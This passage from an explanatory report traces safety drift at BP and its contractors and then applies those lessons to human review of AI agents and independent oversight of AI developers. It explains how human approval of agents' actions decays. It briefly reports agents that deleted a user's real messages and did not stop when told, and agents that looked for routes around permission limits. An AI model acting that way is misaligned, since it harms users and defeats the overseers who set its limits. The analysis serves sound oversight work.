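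Cost pressure was as strong in the Gulf as it had been at Texas City. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), a presidential inquiry, reported in *Deep Water* that the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. It listed several decisions that saved time and increased risk, but its investigators found no evidence that anyone had knowingly chosen money over safety. After Texas City, the Baker panel had likewise found no evidence that BP had intentionally skimped on safety, while the Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting", according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007). These two findings can both be true, because a manager who sees costs every week and a reassuring injury rate every month can spend too little on safety without intending to.

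In 2011 the federal offshore regulator found that most of the performance reviews it examined for BP's Macondo staff recorded cost savings but included no comparable measure of safety. Transocean based its executives' safety bonuses largely on injury rates. It paid those bonuses for 2010, when nine of its employees died on the Deepwater Horizon, and told shareholders that it had been the company's "best year in safety performance". After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

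BP also reorganized its drilling staff weeks before the blowout, moving engineers who had reported to the operations manager into a separate engineering line. An independent technical authority needs this kind of separation, but BP made the change in the middle of a difficult well and did not settle who could decide what. Three days before the explosion, John Guide, who managed the well from Houston, asked his new boss "What is my authority?" and complained about a stream of last-minute changes.

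After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP had never assessed how budget cuts, staff reductions and reorganizations would affect the refinery's safety, and it asked OSHA to require such reviews under its process safety rule. OSHA has not done so, and this is the only one of the 26 recommendations that remains open. The rule does not cover offshore drilling, so the change would not have bound BP in the Gulf, but BP could have conducted such reviews there voluntarily.

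Two senior managers from BP and two from Transocean visited the rig on the day it exploded, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cause a missed day of work. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes the visit in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). The managers asked about hazards such as slips and falls, and checked details such as the inspection dates on safety harnesses. When they reached the drillers' cabin, the crew was arguing over a confusing test of the well, and the visitors moved on to avoid getting in the way. One of them later asked a rig manager whether the test had gone well, and got a thumbs-up.

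Overdue maintenance would have been a better subject for such a visit. BP's own audit of the rig in September 2009 had found 390 overdue jobs. It also found that some corrections Transocean had recorded as complete had lapsed or had not been made properly.

### The negative pressure test

The negative pressure test that confused the crew was the last good chance to prevent the blowout. The crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well until BP could send another vessel to produce oil from it. Halliburton, another contractor, had pumped cement to the bottom to keep oil and gas out. Heavy drilling mud also held them back, but the crew was about to replace much of it with seawater, which is far lighter. BP had a team aboard that could have examined the cement with acoustic instruments, but it sent the team home that morning without using them. This left the negative pressure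 test as the only check on the cement seal.

In this test, the crew lowers the pressure in the well to check whether the cement keeps oil and gas out. They release the pressure in a pipe until the gauge reads zero, close the pipe and wait. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure rises, oil or gas is probably entering the well.

At Macondo the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but each time it rose again, the last time to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then tried the kill line, a second pipe leading to the same part of the well. Its pressure stayed at zero, and nothing flowed for 30 minutes. Two open pipes to the same space should show the same pressure, so one reading had to be misleading. A Transocean supervisor attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", in which mud above a rubber seal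 pressed down on the fluid below. BP's two representatives on the rig accepted this explanation and declared the test a success. None of the experts the National Commission's staff consulted thought it made sense.

Everyone who judged the test had been trying for weeks to finish the well. According to the Commission, neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for interpreting it, government rules did not require one, and nobody had to consult an engineer on shore about an odd result. The crew made the same mistake NASA's managers had made about cold O-rings. They explained away the high pressure when they should have treated the test as failed until someone proved that the cement was sound.

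A telephone call to the office was not a sufficient safeguard. At about 8:50 that evening, one of BP's representatives discussed the test by telephone with a BP engineer in Houston, who replied that the two readings could not both be right. The representative said he was satisfied, and the engineer, who had helped design the well and was not an independent reviewer, did not stop the work. Oil and gas had probably begun to enter the well by then, and the explosion came about an hour later.

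For a simple independent check, BP could have specified in writing beforehand that a pass meant zero pressure and no flow on both pipes. An engineer with no responsibility for the well's cost could then have read the figures, which the rig was already transmitting to Houston, and the crew could have kept the mud in place until that engineer agreed. The rig cost about $1 million a day, so a 12-hour delay would have cost about $500,000. The disaster cost BP about $65 billion, so such delays would have paid for themselves if they prevented one disaster like it in 130,000 wells.

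BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) found no single cause. It described eight barriers that failed in turn, including Halliburton's cement, the misread test, the crew's slowness in noticing the flow, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well. It stated that BP's representatives and Transocean's crew both misread the test. This account agrees with most of what later inquiries found about the rig. But the report largely ignored budgets, the reorganization and BP's management system, so it could not explain why BP had left so much to two men on the rig. In 2014 a federal judge assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton.

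### Changes after 2010

BP's second round of reforms gave more power to people outside production management. In September 2010 its incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a central Safety and Operational Risk function with the authority to intervene in any of BP's technical activities. The function placed its own specialists in the operating businesses, and its head reported to Dudley. BP also put its drilling under one global organization and based bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 entirely on safety. In November Bowman, who had served on the Baker panel, joined BP's board.

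In its 2012 plea agreement with the US government, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes over Macondo and accepted two outside monitors for four years each, one for process safety and one for ethics. The process safety monitor reviewed BP's deepwater drilling in the Gulf.

BP's published count of its most serious process safety events, mainly large leaks, fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. Chance cannot explain so large a drop, but BP sold Texas City and another large refinery in 2013 and had been selling other assets since 2010, so it had fewer places where leaks could happen. No similar company without the reforms served as a comparison. BP has not published how often the central function overruled a business, which would be a more direct measure of whether its authority was real.

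On September 20, 2022, a fire at the Toledo refinery killed Ben and Max Morrissey, brothers who worked there. The Chemical Safety Board's final report (2024) describes a day of equipment trouble and thousands of alarms. Liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, overflowed a tower and reached a drum meant for fuel gas. The brothers drained the liquid from the drum onto the ground, and its vapor ignited. BP still operated the refinery and owned half of it. An overfilled tower had also started the Texas City disaster, and the agency concluded that companies need systems to share such lessons with every site.

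After a refinery exploded, the outside monitor watched BP's refineries, but the next disaster came from a well. The court's monitor then watched drilling, and the next deaths from an overfilled tower were in a refinery fire. That one fire shows the same mismatch between what was monitored and where the accident happened, though it does not show that BP's second reform failed as a whole.

### The present standing of the Chemical Safety Board

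The Chemical Safety Board can investigate and recommend, but it cannot fine anyone or compel a change. Congress created it in 1990 on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The latest White House budget proposal is President Trump's sixth attempt since 2017 to end the board's funding, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster.

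The White House argues that the Chemical Safety Board duplicates work by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. The board's defenders reply that regulators look for broken rules, while the board also examines causes that no rule covers. The Texas City case supports the defenders' argument. OSHA had inspected the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, without recognizing the danger of a catastrophe, and no rule required BP to assess the effect of its budget cuts.

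Congress has so far continued to fund the Chemical Safety Board. It approved $14 million for fiscal year 2026, Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reported, and the president signed the bill, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). On May 26, 2026, a disaster at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people. Days later, while the board was investigating the deaths, House appropriators took up a proposal to cut its budget to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* (2026). A House committee then approved $14 million instead, KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported, but both chambers and the president still had to approve the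 money.

The agency's board, which by law has five members, also has three vacancies, according to a post by the congresswoman for Longview's district quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*. An investigator whose existence is threatened every year may struggle to keep experienced staff and to follow a recommendation for nine years, as one of BP's required.

### Signs of decay that an outsider could track

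BP's history suggests several signs that journalists, investors or regulators could watch for without access to internal files.

| Sign | What happened at BP and its contractor | Where an outsider could look |
|---|---|---|
| The reform covers only the kind of site that had the last accident | The monitor watched refineries, not drilling | The monitor's terms of reference |
| Hazards remain after the company has closed its list of corrections | OSHA found more violations at Toledo | Inspection records |
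| Safety bonuses depend on personal injuries | Transocean rewarded its executives for 2010 | Annual reports on executive pay |
| Budgets or reporting lines change without a safety review | BP cut refinery budgets and reorganized its drilling staff | Company announcements, followed by a request for the review |
| Results for single sites disappear into averages | BP's executives saw combined refinery figures | Published safety data |
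| Outside scrutiny has a fixed end date | The monitors had terms of four or five years | Contracts and court orders |

Averages are especially likely to hide a problem at a single site. The Department of Energy (2007), summarizing the Baker panel's findings, noted that refinery-specific data got lost as it moved up BP's reporting chain. Suppose four of five equal-sized refineries each have 1 percent of their inspections overdue and the fifth has 21 percent. The company reports an average of 5 percent, which looks tolerable and gives directors no reason to ask about the fifth refinery. An outsider should therefore ask for the worst site's figure as well as the average.

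Fixed end dates are harder to avoid, because few companies would accept a permanent monitor. A company could instead make the monitor's departure depend on results, such as two consecutive years without a repeat audit finding. Permanence is not enough to preserve influence, since NASA's headquarters safety office had no end date after Challenger and still lost influence.

All these signs come from looking back at one company after its disasters, and many companies that show them will never have a major accident. If, for example, one reform in five is decaying, and a given sign appears in 80 percent of decaying reforms and 30 percent of sound ones, seeing the sign raises the probability of decay from 20 to 40 percent (0.16 ÷ 0.40). A second sign of the same strength raises it to 64 percent, but only if the two are independent, and one round of cost-cutting can easily produce several signs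 at once. An outsider who notices a sign should therefore ask for records that could settle whether the reform is decaying, such as the age of every overdue correction at each site, including sites that contractors own.

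## Keeping human review of AI outputs and actions meaningful

Many organizations rely on a person to approve the work of AI systems. An engineer approves code that a model wrote, a loan officer confirms a recommendation, or a user allows an agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks) to run a command. This approval can become a formality, as a plant manager's signature can, and probably sooner, because AI systems produce work much faster than anyone can read it.

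### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed record comes from a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

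Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The number that no human reviewed therefore rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

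Yet the share of pull requests that engineers merged hardly changed, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This may mean that much of the old review was unnecessary, or that automated review replaced it adequately. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. AI-written changes also received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes by the same author, adjusted for size and month.

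Reviewers may also have stopped looking, and these measures could not show it. If reviewers approve everything, the merge rate stays high, and engineers undo a change only after someone notices a fault. Code that nobody understands may cause no trouble for years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, which is all their data support. The company could have learned more by planting faults or having engineers re-examine a sample of silently approved changes.

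Results from public projects are also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of five agents drew more comments. Both results can be true if the newer changes are longer.

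### How often people approve an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests if 99 percent were harmless.

Planting an error is a better way to test whether human review works. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the planted command 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

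Anthropic sells the automatic checker that it compared with these testers. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and people may guard their own work better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The fall to 5 percent may also be partly due to fast clickers, who reach 50 prompts sooner.

People did much better in a shorter test with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones, although 35 percent of these participants let the assistant read private messages. Anthropic's testers saw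 a single bad command among many ordinary ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so this difference probably explains some of the gap, but the two tests also differed in their tasks and participants.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80. In 31 reports, some of which may be among those 80, the prompt did not tell users what they were approving. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the script.

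People who turn off approvals may still be paying attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

### Why approval decays

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Most approval screens also make refusing take more effort than accepting, because accepting takes one click and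 refusing means explaining why or finding another way to do the job.

Repetition also makes human review worse. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions soon do it badly. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his comparison with a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but eventually misses a real emergency after weeks of false ones. He called this normalization of deviance. Brandwine relied on experience rather than measurements, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits his account. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly warns that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they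 trust the agent more.

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need for review. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also cite an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked the machine's advice more. Holding reviewers accountable is therefore worth trying, but it would be unfair if they lacked the time or information to do better.

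### Testing whether a reviewer has real power

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls review "fictional human oversight" when reviewers lack the means to judge independently. It proposes that organizations test whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to do so. An organization can turn each condition into a question and answer it from its records.

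| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Can the reviewer find planted faults without help from an AI system? |
| Time | Does she have as long for each case as a careful review takes? |
| Evidence | Can she open the original data as well as the AI's summary? |
| Authority | Has a refusal of hers ever stopped a release or changed a decision? |
| Protection | What happened to the reviewers who refused most often? |

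Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest tracking average review time, the detection rate for planted errors, and how often reviewers override the system or pass a case to someone senior. Their paper argues for these measures but reports no trial of them. The measures are still better evidence of meaningful review than the usual log showing that somebody clicked "approve".

A reviewer with all five means still cannot see a problem that appears only across thousands of cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient in real time. A system designer checks weeks of results for falling accuracy, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to have the model retrained. The framework judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less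 severe, so completing a review does not count as a success in itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

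Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum review time or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers find. An organization could therefore appoint a trained person with full authority and never learn that she approves everything. Most coding agents are outside both articles because they are not high-risk systems under the Act.

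These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts.

### Designing the review

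Suppose a company's agent maintains its servers, and one engineer has to approve 200 of its actions a day. At 90 seconds each, the approvals take five hours. If she also has other work, she will probably speed up. At the eight seconds that Yan's participants took, she would finish in 27 minutes, and her log would look the same.

The company should start by sorting the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them, so that people review only the ones that matter. Suppose 150 of the 200 actions affect only a test copy that the team can restore. The agent may take these without asking, and the system logs them. Another 20, such as deleting backups, are never part of the agent's job, so the system blocks them. The remaining 30 affect live services or customers, so a person reviews them, which takes two hours at four minutes each.

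Fewer prompts do not by themselves make people more careful. In one version of Yan's test, a model approved the actions it judged safe and left people with 10 decisions instead of 18. They blocked 53.9 percent of the improper actions, no better than the people who made all 18 decisions. The session was too short to show much fatigue, but the result suggests the engineer must spend the time she saves on the remaining decisions.

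Each request should describe the action's effect, such as "deletes 4,120 customer records, no backup exists", because the command alone may mean little to the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge them as a whole. This works for changes the agent can prepare without applying them.

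A reviewer should commit to a view before she sees the AI's. A loan officer can read the file and record a decision before the recommendation appears. A code reviewer can write down which parts of the program the change should affect, then compare her list with what the agent altered. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a company should expect complaints.

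The company then plants one error a day among the 30 requests. That gives about 20 a month, enough for a rough detection rate but too few to keep the engineer much more alert. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with blatant and silent defects planted in a coding agent's work, shows what else to record. It separately measured how carefully people thought they had checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect. A reviewer can feel thorough and run several tests but still miss the fault.

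Planted errors test only for faults that somebody anticipated, so a second engineer should also re-review a random sample each week without knowing the first verdict. The sample should include some of the 150 actions that ran without approval, because the company may have been wrong to exempt them.

Each reviewer's load also needs a fixed limit. If 45 requests arrive on a day planned for 30, 15 should wait or go to another qualified reviewer. Managers will dislike the delay, but without a limit, production pressure will determine how long each review takes. Anthropic's results suggest that long runs of prompts are harmful, but they do not show what limit would be safe.

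Finally, the company tracks overrides, meaning how often each reviewer refuses a request. Suppose a reviewer handles 600 requests in a month, and blind re-reviews suggest that 5 percent of them, or 30, should be refused. If she catches 70 percent of those, she would refuse about 21. If she refused only two, she is almost certainly missing most of them. The company should not make the number a target, because she could reach it by refusing harmless requests. Someone should check a sample of her refusals and count how many her managers reversed.

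For code, the company could add oral audits of the kind Bodkin and colleagues propose. The people responsible for a piece of work would explain, without AI help, what it does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. If they did not understand a quarter of the work they had accepted, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one piece they did not understand (1 − 0.75^17). If the share were 5 percent, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. These audits would be much harder to fake than an approval, though nobody seems to have tried them yet.

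| Step | Tested on review of AI work? | Where the rest of the case comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cut approvals | Yes, in one simulation, with no gain in detection | Surveys and incident reports on prompt fatigue |
| Commit to a view first | Yes, for AI advice, but apparently not for agents' actions | Independent double-checks in laboratory tests |
| Plant errors | Yes, to measure detection | Visual search experiments, for improving detection |
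| Re-review blind | Apparently not | Pollution audits and crime laboratories |
| Limit the load | Only indirectly, since detection fell in long sessions | Observations of rushed work in other industries |
| Track overrides | Proposed but apparently not tested | The same idea applied to waivers and corrections |

### AI reviewers of AI work

Organizations short of human reviewers are already using other AI systems as reviewers, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon as saying that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output. Such a copy can read everything and does not get tired. But a second checker, human or AI, adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to misread an instruction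 in the same way.

Even models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Choosing a reviewer model from another developer should still help, but one cannot assume its errors are independent.

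How often developers merge AI-reviewed code is only weak evidence of how well the AI reviewed it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that, at any given time, bot-written pull requests that Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, had reviewed were 21.5 percent less likely to merge than pull requests it had not reviewed. But the bots' work may have been worse to begin with, and the result does not show how many faults Copilot found.

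An organization that plants errors can measure directly how much two reviewers' misses overlap, because it knows which errors both missed. Anthropic's experiment provides enough data to do this for human testers and an automatic checker. The checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Using both would therefore have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The correlation between their misses was low, at about 0.09, so the testers added little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands overall.

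An AI reviewer should therefore get the original requirements and run its own tests before reading the author's explanation. The organization should also plant the same errors in work that the AI and human reviewers check, and assign people to look for the kinds of fault that the AI tends to miss.

### Limits in place of approvals

If people refuse only one dangerous command in seven, an organization may gain more by making such commands impossible, because technical limits, like an interlock, are as strict on the 200th action as on the first. Amazon does this by combining fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task, according to The Next Web. Every agent also has its own identity in the logs, and whoever deployed it is accountable for what it does.

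Limits on what an agent can do have to be set outside the model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. An agent without permission to delete messages could not have done this.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in August 2026, when it made automatic checking the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. However, its checker judges each action, so it is closer to an AI reviewer than to a fixed limit. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic checking. These were not typical sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which mode.

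Limits cover only harms that someone foresaw, and an agent may look for a way around them. Brandwine described agents that fixate on deleting and rebuilding a database when asked to upgrade it, and that look for another route when told they lack permission. He has had better results when he also explains the harm the action would cause. Limiting the effect, such as by giving the agent no credentials that can alter live data, is safer than banning one command.

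The software that applies a limit can also misclassify an action. When Yan used a model to sort agents' tools by their consequences, a simulated ban failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have covered and blocked 4 percent that it should have allowed.

Users are often poor at setting their own limits. In the same study, people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, although the groups were not fully randomized. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the improper actions they were asked about. Their few "never" rules stopped every action they covered. Limits also loosen over time. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for system commands, often broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share was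 rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Someone outside the team that wants the work done should therefore approve any loosening, and each exception should expire, as a waiver should.

Some decisions still need a person. No fixed limit can settle whether a particular applicant deserves a loan, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. People may also be more useful earlier in the process. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Many of those rejections probably express a preference rather than correct an error, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of commands. A company could have an engineer approve the plan and limits for a task, let the agent work within them, and consult the engineer again only when the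 agent needs to exceed them.

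## Independent authority over the training and release of AI models

A person who approves an agent's actions works within limits that other people have set. The developer's executives make the larger decisions, such as whether to start a training run, use a new model internally or release it. None of the voluntary arrangements that leading US developers made in 2026 lets anyone outside the company block these decisions.

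OpenAI is a partial exception because it has a nonprofit above it. When the company restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments about its safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the nonprofit kept total control only over these decisions. If so, the nonprofit's board could halt a training run. But if the board hears about the run only from the executives who want it, it is in the same position as the senior NASA reviewers who depended on the booster project's analysis.

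### The argument that developers are drifting

In their September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that the four mechanisms they found in earlier disasters are all present at the leading AI developers. Commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China put the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. Safety staff can document a problem but lack the authority to change the outcome. The companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft.

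Barkett and colleagues think these conditions are worse than the ones at NASA or Boeing. NASA had mature procedures when it drifted, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. The leading AI developers are not much more than a decade old and are still writing their standards, so a practice that would violate a mature standard can become the standard. People learn to evaluate advanced models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

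The analogy has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model will behave well. AI developers also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although Thiokol's engineers knew about the O-rings and Challenger was still lost. The hardest problem is that new standards often need changing, so a looser rule may be a sensible correction. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking the timing of revisions, which should follow new safety information if a company is learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if it is drifting. They have not yet run this test, and they say the evidence so far is consistent with drift but does not prove it.

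### Frameworks and safety cases that developers write themselves

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out numbered safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not published the detailed warning-sign tests for level four it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level four.

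Both accounts can be accurate. An auditor who compared Anthropic's practice with its current policy could have found nothing wrong, because the company had changed the policy before it had to keep the promise. The auditor would find the difference only by checking against the 2023 version, just as an auditor at a chemical plant can find drift that has been written into the plant's procedures only by checking against the original hazard analysis.

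A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the change makes a safety limit depend on a competitor's progress, the kind of provision Barkett and colleagues expect to find in a drifting company. One revision isn't enough to establish a trend, and Anthropic's later decision to admit outside evaluators is evidence against drift.

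OpenAI has called for safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough) before large training runs. The timing matters because an AI model can do harm during training or testing, whereas a space shuttle was mainly dangerous once it launched. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. However, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft missed the key dangers even with an independent adviser involved, and a developer that both writes and accepts its own safety case has less protection than the Nimrod had.

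### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have often had limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same.

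Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The article adds that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when they really matter, which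 leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. This is a good arrangement because a company that uses a redaction to hide an unwelcome finding risks a public complaint.

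METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic can therefore still keep a review of one of the most serious risks private, although it has said it may expand SecureBio's rights.

Payment also varies. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, but developers give it free access and computing credits, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm it has also named as an evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

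METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, citing, among other problems, a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report came out on October 20 and November 5, according to its web page. Reviews published that late cannot delay a decision based on the current report, though they can improve the next one.

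### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's program is narrower. The company names four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16), and thezvi gives their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
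| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards (reinforcement learning) | Covers one run, not the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

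Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. Outsiders can answer a defined question in that time, but they have little chance to see practice change. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for detecting procedural drift, because an assessor could find every tested safeguard adequate without learning that staff routinely bypass a different one.

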